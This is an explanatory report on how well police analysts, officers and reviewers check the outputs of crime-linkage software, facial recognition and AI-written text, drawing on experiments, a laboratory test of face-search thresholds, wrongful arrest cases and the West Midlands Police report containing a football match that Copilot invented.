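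The software, called LATIS, starts from one offence and ranks others by the probability that the same person committed them. Coloured cells show how much each of five features contributed to the score: the offender's method, the distance between the offences, the time between them, the time of day and the difference in the victims' ages. Analysts can also open a behavioural matrix, a grid that shows which behaviours the offences share and doesn't use the software's predictions. Analysts traditionally made these grids by hand.

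Three analysts and three senior analysts volunteered. Four of them worked through three crime series they didn't already know, and the other two had time for only two series, for 16 sessions in total. Sessions usually took 75 to 120 minutes. The screen showed the 20 highest-ranked offences, and at least one of them was truly linked to the starting offence. Neither the analysts nor the researchers in the room had been told this.

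Eye tracking showed that the analysts looked most often at the case reference numbers, which they used to find more information in other databases, and then at distance and similarity of method. They looked less at the other three features. They stopped reading the probability scores partway down the list but kept checking distance and method for some lower-ranked cases. In a survey, they rated the tool highly for ease of use but gave mixed answers on whether it was useful.

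Mouse tracking showed that the analysts opened the behavioural matrix 279 times, at least ten times in 12 of the 16 sessions. On 260 of those occasions they compared just one offence with the starting offence. Woodhams and colleagues conclude that analysts used the predictions selectively and often checked them against behavioural evidence.

The average time that the matrix stayed open fell from 2.5 minutes in the first session to 1.7 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Woodhams and colleagues attribute this to a simpler case and growing familiarity with the tool. It could also be the start of complacency, but three sessions are too few to tell. Individual analysts differed widely in their use of the matrix. One opened it four times in the first session and only once in each of the next two, for about 19 and 11 seconds. They may have checked the cases in another database, which the eye tracker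 couldn't record.

The researchers didn't plant any wrong predictions, compare the analysts' work with and without the software, or report how many links the analysts got right. The results therefore show that these analysts checked the software's output, but not whether their checks caught its mistakes. The matrix is also only partly independent of the predictions, because both rely on the behaviours recorded in the database, so an error in recording an offence could affect both.

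The software also drew a chart comparing the offences on the five features, but this chart accidentally used incorrect data. Participants noticed and told the researchers, who discarded the results for that chart. This is encouraging, but Woodhams and colleagues don't say how many analysts noticed, how long it took them or how obvious the error was.

Other features of the study probably encouraged careful work. The analysts knew they were being studied, two researchers sat with them, and they had much more time per case than a bank analyst has per alert. An analyst working alone through a backlog might check less. The tool's developers and agency staff were also among the paper's authors, and the agency helped fund the work.

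### An experiment on risk scores

A master's student at Brunel University designed an experiment that would test professionals more directly. According to the College of Policing's *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts* (2026), participants read a fictional counter-terrorism case over three screens. The case contains five possible warning signs, such as travel and online searches, each with a plausible innocent explanation. One group sees no AI output, while four others see a risk score with a stated accuracy and a suggested action. All participants then explain their decisions.

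The student sought at least 120 participants, about 24 per group, with experience in law enforcement or intelligence, including fraud risk analysts. The study was due to finish in September 2026, and the project's July description contains no results. Groups of 24 could reveal only a large effect. If half of one group wanted to act on the case, the share in another would have to differ by roughly 28 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The case is deliberately ambiguous, so the experiment could show that a score changes decisions but not that it makes them worse.

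The project also aims to measure whether analysts feel less responsible once an AI seems to have answered the question. Its description cites a 2023 paper by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on "selective adherence" among public sector decision-makers, meaning that they follow an algorithm's advice when it fits what they already believe. Selective adherence is easy to mistake for independent judgement because people who do it sometimes overrule the algorithm. For example, a detective who accepts high risk scores for one ethnic group and questions them for another may overrule the algorithm often enough to seem independent.

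### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in who took part and in what participants could check:

| Experiment | Participants | Planted errors? | Other case records available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dror and Wertheim | Working fingerprint examiners, unaware of the study | Yes | No |
| Howard and colleagues | Public | Yes | No |
| Stewart and Kukucka | Public | Yes | No |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Public | Yes | No |
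| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets and young members of the public | Yes | No |
| Woodhams and colleagues | Crime analysts, aware of the study | No | Yes |

In the experiments with planted errors, participants could consult only the images, the machine's output and, in some cases, a guide to the aircraft or invented details about the robbery candidates. The analysts who could consult other records faced no planted errors. The hopeful and worrying results therefore don't contradict each other. None of these experiments tested how well people overrule a machine when they can check other evidence, such as where the suspect was that night, although defenders of human review mostly rely on that ability.

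Expertise helps somewhat. The cadets were better than the public at recognising aircraft and followed wrong advice less often. But reordering the candidate list still affected the fingerprint examiners, who were also experts. Dror and Wertheim argue that experts work quickly by paying attention selectively and relying on expectations, which can also lead them to miss things. An expert who has learned that the top candidate is usually right may give the others less attention than a beginner would.

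Difficulty and haste both seem to increase deference. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's decision had more influence when the faces were masked. A blurred CCTV image might have a similar effect. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* states its main finding in its title. The fingerprint examiners were also most affected by the order of the list when they spent little time on a comparison. These results suggest that a force shouldn't assume officers who do well with clear images and plenty of time will do as well with poor images when rushed at the end of a shift.

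Having to answer for a decision may reduce deference. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier research in which social accountability lowered automation bias. Detectives who expect a defence lawyer to question them may therefore check machine output more carefully than intelligence analysts whose work stays secret. This would support naming a decision-maker, but only if that person expects someone to examine the decision.

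People may also treat software's output differently depending on how often it is wrong. In several experiments, the software was wrong about half the time so that researchers would have enough errors to count, but real tools are wrong much less often. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that software can help people notice rare mismatched faces, but that its verdict can also bias them. A person and the software together can outperform either one alone only if the person corrects the software's errors and accepts its answer when their own is wrong.

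### Bank alerts, language models and agents

None of these experiments tested bank staff who review alerts, and the results may not carry over to them. An analyst who knows that most alerts are false has learned to distrust the software when it flags a payment. But when a tool recommends closing an alert, the recommendation matches what the analyst already expects, so mistakenly deferring to it looks like ordinary good judgement. An experiment with bank staff would need to test both kinds of output, since they might scrutinise flags but accept recommendations to close without checking.

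The participants also worked with ranks, labels, scores or short recommendations, not long reports from a language model. The software used in the older experiments has since improved, so its error rates are mostly of historical interest, but an officer who compares two faces today does much the same task as Howard's volunteers. Reviewing a language model's report is different because the report may contain dozens of claims, and a reviewer who accepts the conclusion may never notice which claim it depends on.

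Copilot invented a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham, and West Midlands Police used it as part of the case for keeping Maccabi's fans away from a game in Birmingham. Senior officers repeated inaccurate information from Copilot at safety meetings and in evidence to MPs, according to *Will AI tools make better police officers?* (Karanasios, 2026). Anyone with a fixture list could have found the mistake, so their failure to catch it had little to do with expertise. But one incident can't show how often officers accept false AI output, because nobody counted the times they rejected it.

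An agent makes decisions that its finished report may not show, such as which Peter Hale to follow or when to stop searching. Mitchell and colleagues describe programmers who trusted an agent's plan as a guide to what it would do, which suggests that investigators might do the same. All of these experiments planted the error in the final answer. To measure that trust, researchers would have to plant an error in one of the agent's early steps and see whether the analyst traced it back.

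## Whether checks after a face match add independent evidence

A check on a face match helps only if an innocent lookalike is less likely to pass it than the offender. Officers who compare the photographs again, or show the matched face to a witness, rely on the same resemblance that produced the match. Bank or phone records can add independent evidence because they don't depend on appearance.

### How a face search works

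A search for a face in an old image usually has five steps:

1. Software finds the face in the image, known as the probe, and converts it into a template, a set of numbers that describes it.
2. The software compares this template with the template of every photograph in a database and gives each pair a similarity score.
3. It drops photographs that score below a threshold and ranks the rest as candidates, up to a set number.
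4. A trained operator looks through the candidates and decides whether any of them is the person in the probe.
5. An investigator compares the images again and looks for other evidence.

Russell Webster, who runs a website on drugs and crime, outlines the process in his summary of a POST briefing, and *Police use of facial recognition* gives a similar account.

A face-match score measures how alike two photographs look, not the chance that they show the same person. That chance also depends on whether the offender is in the database. When software in Jacksonville, Florida, flagged Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match" for someone who had sold a stolen car, it did not mean there was an 85 percent chance that he had sold it.

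### The laboratory test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database. The test used photographs of 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs. It included 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

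With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold it also returns candidates, all of them wrong, when the right person is absent. Raising the threshold removes wrong candidates but also some right ones.

| Threshold | Right person returned, when in the database | Wrong person returned, when the right one is absent |
|---|---|---|
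| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

Suppose police run 1,000 searches and the offender is in the database for 200 of them. At a threshold of 0.80, the software returns the offender in 198 searches and only wrong people in about 22 others, so 90 percent of the searches that return anyone include the offender. At 0.70, it returns the offender in all 200 searches but only wrong people in 261 others, and the share falls to 43 percent. An officer who doesn't know the threshold can't tell how much checking a match needs.

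The error rates also differed between groups. These are the shares of searches that returned a wrong person when the right one was absent:

| Person in the probe | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 8.4% |

Only 60 Black women took part, so the 9.9 percent figure could easily be several points too high or too low. At a threshold of 0.85, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. At 0.90, there were no false matches, but the software found only 87 percent of the Black people who were in the database, compared with 91 percent of the white people and 98 percent of the Asian people.

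False matches mainly harm people whose photographs are in the database, because one of them becomes a suspect. Most wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image. The laboratory estimated who would be the top candidate in false matches at a threshold of 0.70 if the probe images followed the pattern of police arrests. Black women account for about 1 percent of those arrests but would be 9 percent of the wrong top candidates, while white men account for 69 percent of the arrests and would be 29 percent. The test database held roughly equal numbers from each group, unlike a real one, so the imbalance in practice could be larger or smaller.

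Police searches are harder than these. The test photographs were in focus and generally well posed, with the eyes about 200 pixels apart, while a CCTV still may show a small, blurred face from above. The national database holds about 19 million custody images, about 105 times as many as the test database. If every stored photograph had the same small chance of causing a false match, the 0.2 percent error rate at 0.85 could rise to as much as 19 percent.

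### The threshold change of November 2024

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) then raised the threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias, but reversed the change after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to the following month, while Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* places both the announcement and the reversal in November.

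At the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. In the laboratory, even a threshold of 0.90 kept 92 percent of the correct matches. If police searches behaved the same way, only about 15 of every 56 searches with a possible match had found the right person, and the other 41 had returned only the wrong people. This would weaken the forces' complaint, which would be strong if most of the lost matches were correct.

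That estimate is probably too harsh, because blurred images lower the scores of correct matches too. To find out how many good leads the higher threshold removed, forces would have to record which candidates later proved correct. Inspectors found two years later that forces often lacked the information to judge how well they used face search, according to Biometric Update.

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's findings, searches at the operational setting find people who are in the database over 99 percent of the time. Only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reached that rate in the laboratory's results, which suggests that police use a threshold in that range.

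A low threshold does no harm if the people who check the candidates reject the wrong ones. The Home Office relies on them to do this, and says they must "always seek additional corroborative lines of enquiry". Whether the lower threshold was reasonable therefore depends on how well those checks work.

The software should improve. Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has chosen a replacement from another supplier, Idemia, and says police can use it at settings with no significant variation between groups. Even if the new software produced fewer false matches, officers would still need a check that could expose those that remained.

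### A second look at the photographs

In Alvi Choudhury's case, an officer checked the face match by comparing the images. Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error* reports that Choudhury told the Guardian the man in the footage looked about ten years younger than him, with lighter skin, a bigger nose, smaller lips and no beard. Police held Choudhury for nearly ten hours over a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes. They already had his details because of another mistaken arrest, in 2021.

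A second look can add some evidence. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, volunteers who saw the label "same person" accepted 72 percent of the pairs that really matched and 25 percent of those that didn't. If officers did the same, and the chance that a matched man was the offender was 50 percent before they looked, their approval would raise it to 74 percent, so about one in four of the men they approved would still be innocent.

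False matches in real searches may be harder to reject than Howard's pairs, because the software picks them from millions of faces for their likeness to the probe. Asking Choudhury where he had been that night and comparing his answer with his phone or work records would have tested the match without relying on his face.

### Why a line-up may add little

A photo line-up mixes the suspect's picture with pictures of "fillers", people whom police know to be innocent. A witness who is guessing will often pick a filler, so picking the suspect is normally some evidence of guilt.

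A lineup is a weaker test of a suspect's guilt when a face search produced the suspect. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested Robert Dillon over an attempted child abduction after software matched him to grainy footage, although he lived and worked 300 miles away. The ACLU argues in his lawsuit that a falsely matched person will resemble the offender because the software is designed to find similar faces. Police then choose fillers who look like the matched person rather than the offender, so the matched person may look more like the face the witness remembers than any of the fillers do.

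An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the matched man is guilty, and that a witness picks the true offender 60 percent of the time. If the man is innocent and police found him in some way unrelated to his looks, suppose the witness picks him 10 percent of the time. The chance that he is guilty after the witness picks him is then:

0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 86 percent

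Now suppose the man came from a face search and looks so much like the offender that the witness would pick him 40 percent of the time even if he were innocent:

0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 60 percent

The witness may be equally confident in both cases, and a jury would probably find the testimony equally persuasive, but in the second case the testimony moves the estimate by only ten points.

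More witnesses don't solve the problem. If two people independently picked the man in the first case, the chance that he was guilty would rise to 97 percent. In the second case it would rise to 69 percent at most, and probably less, because a likeness strong enough to fool one witness is more likely to fool another.

Apart from the face match, the only investigative step that came to light in Jalil Richardson's case was a photo line-up, which police showed to the witness and his brother, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed that he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. He spent 33 days in custody in North Carolina and 53 in Florida before prosecutors dropped the charges. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children as a result.

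The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office denies that the face match was the deciding factor in Richardson's arrest. A year earlier, the sheriff had said of Dillon's case that he would throw out any officer who brought him a face match as grounds for an arrest. Richardson's case nominally met that standard because police had a line-up as well as a match.

Police could make such line-ups fairer by choosing fillers who look as much like the offender as the suspect does, perhaps from other high-scoring candidates they have already ruled out. In a line-up of six equally similar faces, a witness would pick an innocent suspect no more than about 17 percent of the time. With the other numbers unchanged, a witness picking the suspect would then raise the chance that the suspect is guilty to 78 percent. However, the harder choice might make witnesses miss the true offender more often.

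### Records that don't depend on a face

Bank, phone and work records can distinguish a lookalike from the offender because resembling the offender doesn't affect what those records contain. The table starts from the same 50 percent chance of guilt. The officer's rates come from Howard and colleagues, and the others are invented.

| Finding | Chance of this if guilty | Chance of this if an innocent lookalike | Chance of guilt afterwards |
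|---|---|---|---|
| Witness picks him from a line-up | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Officer judges the photographs to match | 72% | 25% | 74% |
| His phone was near the scene, and he lives far away | 50% | 1% | 98% |
| His phone was near the scene, and he lives nearby | 50% | 25% | 67% |
| Someone used his card in his distant home town at the time | 2% | 70% | 3% |

A record can clear a suspect as well as incriminate them, but how much it proves depends on the circumstances. A phone near the scene means much less if its owner lives nearby. Someone else may have used the suspect's card, and the absence of a purchase proves little. Records can also mislead detectives who keep searching until they find something odd. Records are more useful if detectives decide before they search which result would make them drop the suspect.

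Gathering records takes longer than looking at a photograph, and police may need a court order to get them. That delay is a real drawback when a suspect may be dangerous, but it is a weaker reason to skip the records when police are investigating a fraud that ended weeks ago.

### How the case against Angela Lipps continued

In April and May 2025, a woman with stolen identities and fake identity cards withdrew money from banks in Fargo and neighbouring West Fargo, North Dakota. West Fargo police ran the photograph on one of the cards through Clearview AI, a face search product. It returned a picture of Lipps from social media, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. Several people then had a chance to stop the case:

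- An investigator in West Fargo had the same lead and declined to seek a warrant, according to Lipps's lawsuit, as reported in FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*. West Fargo police told MPR News that they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone. They passed the result to Fargo at Fargo's request.
- Lucas Heck, the Fargo detective, could have asked which images West Fargo had searched, telephoned Lipps or sought her bank records. He reportedly wrote in court documents that she matched the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. All three are matters of appearance. Lipps says she has a neck tattoo that the woman in the footage did not.
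- The State's Attorney reviewed the case and a judge approved extradition, according to the police chief's account in Particle.news' *Fargo Police Defend AI-Linked Probe After Woman’s Wrongful Jailing*. Either could have asked what placed Lipps in North Dakota, but both had to rely largely on what the police told them.
- Someone could have interviewed Lipps in Tennessee, where US marshals arrested her on 14 July. She says she spent 108 days in a county jail there without an interview. Part of that time also concerned unrelated probation violations. Fargo police say they didn't learn that she was in custody until 5 December.
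- Jay Greenwood, her defence lawyer, gave the police her bank records and receipts in mid-December, according to FindLaw.

The records showed Lipps making purchases in Tennessee when police claimed she was committing fraud in North Dakota, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). The detective, the prosecutors and a judge then agreed to drop the charges, and she left jail on 24 December, 163 days after her arrest. She made the purchases in the spring, so a check before the arrest could have found them.

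The reviews in this chain were not fully independent, because the detective started from West Fargo's result, and the prosecutor and judge started from the detective's account. Lipps alleges that this account presented the match as a positive identification, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. Biometric Update reports that the city denies this and also disputes the claim that the detective did no further investigation. Greenwood was the first to bring in information that didn't come from a photograph.

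More accurate software might not have helped, because the card could have carried a real picture of Lipps.

Fargo's police chief responded in March 2026 by temporarily barring his officers from using other departments' face recognition and announcing training. The department has since adopted a formal policy, and its interim chief acknowledged that the investigation "could have been more complete", according to A&E Crime + Investigation. Lipps is suing for $10 million. The city has asked the court to dismiss the suit with prejudice, which would prevent her from refiling it, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

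### How many wrongful arrests are known

Attack of the Fanboy reported in September 2026 that Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, an American police accountability organisation, put the number of known wrongful arrests after a face match in the United States at 16 or more. The ACLU had earlier counted at least 15 since 2019, including those of Dillon and Richardson.

Both figures are minimums, because a person can be counted only if they learn that police used face recognition, and an ACLU lawyer says that officers sometimes deliberately avoid making notes about it. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches American police run and how many arrests follow, so the cases are more useful for understanding how checks fail than for estimating how often they fail.

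### What British inspectors found

HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reported in November 2026 on how forces and the National Crime Agency use retrospective facial recognition. Its *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* says that some less experienced investigators didn't always understand that they had to corroborate a possible match. According to Biometric Update, less experienced investigators were also more likely to request searches, so matches often went to the people who most needed to know this rule.

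Inspectors found that some investigators made too few further enquiries before acting. In a small number of cases, officers "relied too heavily" on the results and took inappropriate action, according to passages from the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). These findings show that some officers don't follow the process the Home Office describes, in which officers always seek corroboration. They don't show how often this happens.

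Most training is for the operators who run searches on the Police National Database. Investigators get less, although they are the ones who can look for evidence beyond the photographs. An operator with perfect judgement could reject more lookalikes but couldn't tell from the photographs that one of them was at work 400 miles away.

The Home Office published a survey of 779 users of the database alongside the inspection report. According to Biometric Update, nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers thought it did or were unsure. An officer who thinks it does may regard further enquiries as optional.

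Only 13 percent of eligible users answered the survey. Understanding among those who didn't reply could be worse if the people most interested in the technology were more likely to answer, or better if people with complaints were. The survey also covered only database users, so it can't measure what investigators who only receive the results know.

The inspectorate "couldn't establish with certainty" whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, but it didn't rule this out. Tracing such a link requires records of which searches led to which arrests and how those cases ended, and forces often don't keep them. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to NPCC documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. Police arrested Choudhury two months later. Big Brother Watch cites another British case, of a roofer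 in Harlesden, north-west London, whom police took to court.

The inspectorate wants every force to have a policy by mid-2027, and it wants national training for investigators to cover face recognition. Better training should help officers who don't know that a match needs corroboration, but it would help less if they still treated their own comparison of the photographs as corroboration. The training would therefore have to explain which enquiries are independent of the match.

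### Detroit's corroboration rule

According to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, Fargo had no written policy when it sought Lipps's arrest, but West Fargo and North Dakota state policies already prohibited officers from relying only on a match. Officers can easily satisfy such a rule if almost anything counts as additional evidence.

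Detroit's rule is stricter. Robert Williams, the first person in the United States known to have been wrongly arrested because of a face match, sued the city in 2021 and settled in 2024. Under the settlement, Detroit police may not arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. They need independent and reliable evidence linking a matched person to the crime before putting that person in a line-up.

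This rule addresses the problem in the invented example. If detectives first find that the man's phone was near the scene, the chance that he is guilty may already be high before the witness sees him, so the weaker line-up matters less. If they find nothing, the witness never sees his picture. On the facts reported so far, the rule would have prevented Richardson's arrest.

It is less clear whether the rule would have helped Lipps or Choudhury. A detective could claim that a suspect's build and hair are independent of her facial features, or that an officer's own comparison is independent of the software's. The rule would protect people like them only if courts and supervisors rejected both claims. A workable test of independence is how likely police would be to find the same evidence against an innocent person who looked like the offender.

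The rule can also stop police from confirming a correct match. They may find nothing else to support it, perhaps because the offender paid in cash and left his phone at home. A witness might have recognised him, but under the rule detectives can't show the witness his picture. How much this matters depends on how often it happens and how serious the crimes are.

Evidence of the settlement's effect is thin. The ACLU of Georgia's list of wrongful arrests includes Detroit police's arrest of Porcha Woodruff in February 2023 and none by them since the settlement. Known cases are rare and can take a long time to emerge, so a gap of this length in one city could be due to chance. Detroit's files would be more informative if they recorded how many matched people detectives stopped pursuing for lack of other evidence, and how many of them later turned out to be guilty.

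## Whether reviewers catch errors in AI-written text

In October 2025, West Midlands Police gave a safety committee a report that included a football match Copilot had invented. Senior officers had approved the report.

### How an invented match entered a police report

Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The city's Safety Advisory Group, which the council convenes to advise on safety at football grounds, had to consider whether away fans could attend. The police first planned for them to come, but changed their position after reading official Dutch reports and meeting online with Dutch commanders who had dealt with violent disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

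Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, pieced together what followed in a letter to the Home Secretary. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, drew on about 200 documents and 20 interviews, and called his views preliminary. His letter and the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, give this sequence:

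- On 7 October, police briefed the group orally. Cooke found the main briefing materially accurate, though another officer misstated how many Palestinian flags had burned in Amsterdam.
- On 9 October, the group's chair asked for a clearer rationale for excluding away fans. The operation's most senior commander replied the next day with a letter that contained inaccurate claims about Amsterdam.
- On 16 October, after a second oral briefing that did not repeat those claims, the group advised that no away fans should attend.
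- On 24 October, after public criticism, the group met to consider the matter afresh. It had a new written police report, in which Cooke later identified eight inaccuracies.

One of the eight was a statement that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham on 9 November 2023. No such match took place. Someone from the force told Cooke's inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, and called it "an AI hallucination".

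Craig Guildford, the chief constable, first told MPs that an officer had searched football intelligence systems, found nothing and then "basically Googled", according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* (2026). He later corrected the part about Google. If the rest is right, the force had a warning before it used Copilot's answer, because specialist systems that might be expected to list such a match had no record of it.

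### Who could have caught it

The officer in charge of planning for the match prepared the report, and Cooke writes that it had approval from the most senior level of the force. But some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, where staff should have validated it, and the operation's intelligence commander did not help prepare the report. It also included sensitive intelligence that the force should have redacted, and someone leaked it to the media.

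The Safety Advisory Group was the next check. Its chair had asked for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The Home Affairs Committee criticised the group for not challenging the police, since the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. That criticism is fair, but members of a safety group would normally expect the police to know more about disorder than the group does. Cooke thought the police had argued so emphatically that the group had little or no option but to accept their recommendation.

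Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, told MPs in December that he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence. In the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate's report that contradicted the intelligence.

Several people therefore had a chance to question the claims, but most of them relied on someone else's assurance. *The Sunday Times* instead asked the Dutch police. Only some of the report's material had come from them, so if they did not recognise a claim, that was a reason to check whether the force had taken it from another source, not proof of an error.

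### What the force told MPs

On 1 December, Guildford attributed the West Ham reference to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he told the Home Affairs Committee that the force did not use AI and that he had "a note" on the subject. Six days later he wrote to correct this.

The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it. It had seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had initially told him about it. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and MPs had asked him about AI five weeks before that. He had relied on one unchecked claim to defend another, and the committee accused him of a "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

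The Home Secretary said on 14 January that she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he retired that Friday, according to The Independent's *Ex-West Midlands Police chief could still face conduct probe despite retirement*.

In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The senior officer, who played a lead role in compiling the report, allegedly failed to ensure that it was accurate. The IOPC had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer. The investigation covers people who approved the work as well as the person who used the tool, so it doesn't fit Elish's moral crumple zone.

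### How much of the ban rested on Copilot

The invented match did not cause the ban. The group made its decision on 16 October, eight days before it considered the report that mentioned West Ham. The IOPC says that report "underpinned" the decision, which seems to conflict with Cooke's dates unless the IOPC means the group's later reconsideration.

Copilot may have had an earlier influence, though. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and that the letter of 10 October contained AI-sourced material. The group's chair received that letter before the ban. The committee doesn't specify which of the letter's claims came from Copilot.

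By then the force already leaned towards a ban. On 8 October its commander had formally recommended that the group review whether away fans should attend. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias about the fans' behaviour had influenced both the recommendation and how strongly the force made it. The written report exaggerated what had happened in Amsterdam:

| What the police wrote | What Cooke found |
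|---|---|
| Maccabi fans threw innocent people into the river | A pro-Palestinian group apparently threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentioned one assault on one driver |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | They deployed 1,200, and said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |

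All four errors made the disorder seem worse, and the first reversed the roles of attacker and victim. Random errors by a language model would probably not all exaggerate the disorder. A leading question might explain the pattern, since someone who asks a chatbot to list violence by Maccabi fans is likely to get a one-sided answer. Confirmation bias could have shaped the question, and the answer could have strengthened the bias. But people could have produced every exaggeration in the table without software, and Guildford described the figure of 5,000 as a "professional assumption".

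The force also had real grounds for concern. It had high-confidence intelligence that some local people were calling on others to arm themselves before the match, and Cooke accepted that the fixture was high-risk. On the published evidence, the recommendation was based mainly on the force's own interpretation of events in Amsterdam and on the expected protests and disorder in Birmingham. Copilot probably added some support to a view officers already held. Removing its output might have weakened the written case without changing the advice.

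The force already had official Dutch reports that contradicted its claim about the river, so a reviewer could have corrected the mistake by reading them.

### Why fluent text is harder to review than a score

A reviewer given a risk score of 62 knows which output to question, even if finding the answer takes time, but a reviewer given a long report first has to find the error. Suppose two of a report's 50 factual claims are false. A reviewer who checks ten at random has a 36 percent chance of finding at least one false claim and about a 4 percent chance of finding both. The reviewer would need to check 34 claims to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one.

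If each check takes five minutes, checking all 50 takes over four hours. An analyst might have written the report in that time. People who write from sources do much of the checking as they write, because they already have the document open. A reviewer of an AI draft has to find the document afterwards, and it may not exist if the AI invented the fact.

Reviewers who save time by checking only what looks odd can miss errors in AI-written text, because a language model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. The West Ham claim included an opponent, a competition and an exact date, details that might ordinarily suggest someone had looked the match up.

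Checking that each event happened would not be enough either. It would show that the West Ham match never took place, but the disorder in Amsterdam did happen, and the errors about it concerned who did what and how often. Citations can help the reviewer find the right document faster, but the AI judge that Chaughule and colleagues tested quoted real regulations that didn't apply. Citations also won't point to relevant facts that the draft leaves out.

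The reviewer may not know that a passage came from AI. In *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* (Jacques, 2026), James Arrowsmith, a lawyer at Browne Jacobson, warns that AI has "crept under the radar" through search engines and browser plug-ins. An employee can therefore mistake an AI answer for an ordinary search result. If the answer then goes into a report without a label, a rule requiring extra checks on AI output won't help.

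### Reports drafted from body cameras

In the United States, some police officers use AI to write their incident reports. Some tools expand an officer's notes into a full report, while others start from the transcript of a body camera recording, according to Police1's *Generative AI 101 for police leaders*. Draft One, sold by the body camera manufacturer Axon, uses speech recognition to transcribe the recording and a language model to turn the transcript into a narrative, which the officer edits and signs.

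Errors can enter at each stage. Suppose a man at a noisy roadside says "I never touched him", and the transcript omits the word "never". The language model might then write that he admitted touching the victim. If two people talk at once, the draft may attribute a threat to the wrong one. If the man silently pushed a bag under his car seat, a draft based on sound alone would leave that out unless someone mentioned it.

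The officer is better placed to catch these mistakes than the people who read the West Midlands report, because the officer was at the incident. That advantage is greatest straight afterwards. An officer who reviews five drafts at the end of a shift may remember a stop less clearly than the draft describes it, and may adopt the draft's version.

Using software to draft a police report from footage also changes the report's value as evidence. When an officer writes from memory, the report and the footage are partly separate accounts, so a difference between them can be informative. When software writes the report from the footage, the two will tend to agree because one came from the other. A court that treated this agreement as corroboration would be counting one source twice.

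Expanding an officer's notes carries a different risk. If a chatbot turns two lines into a full page, much of that page must come from something other than the officer's account. In 2025 a federal judge criticised an immigration agent's use of ChatGPT to write a use-of-force report. Courts often decide whether force was justified based on what the officer saw and believed at the time, and a chatbot can supply a typical justification without access to that officer's reasons.

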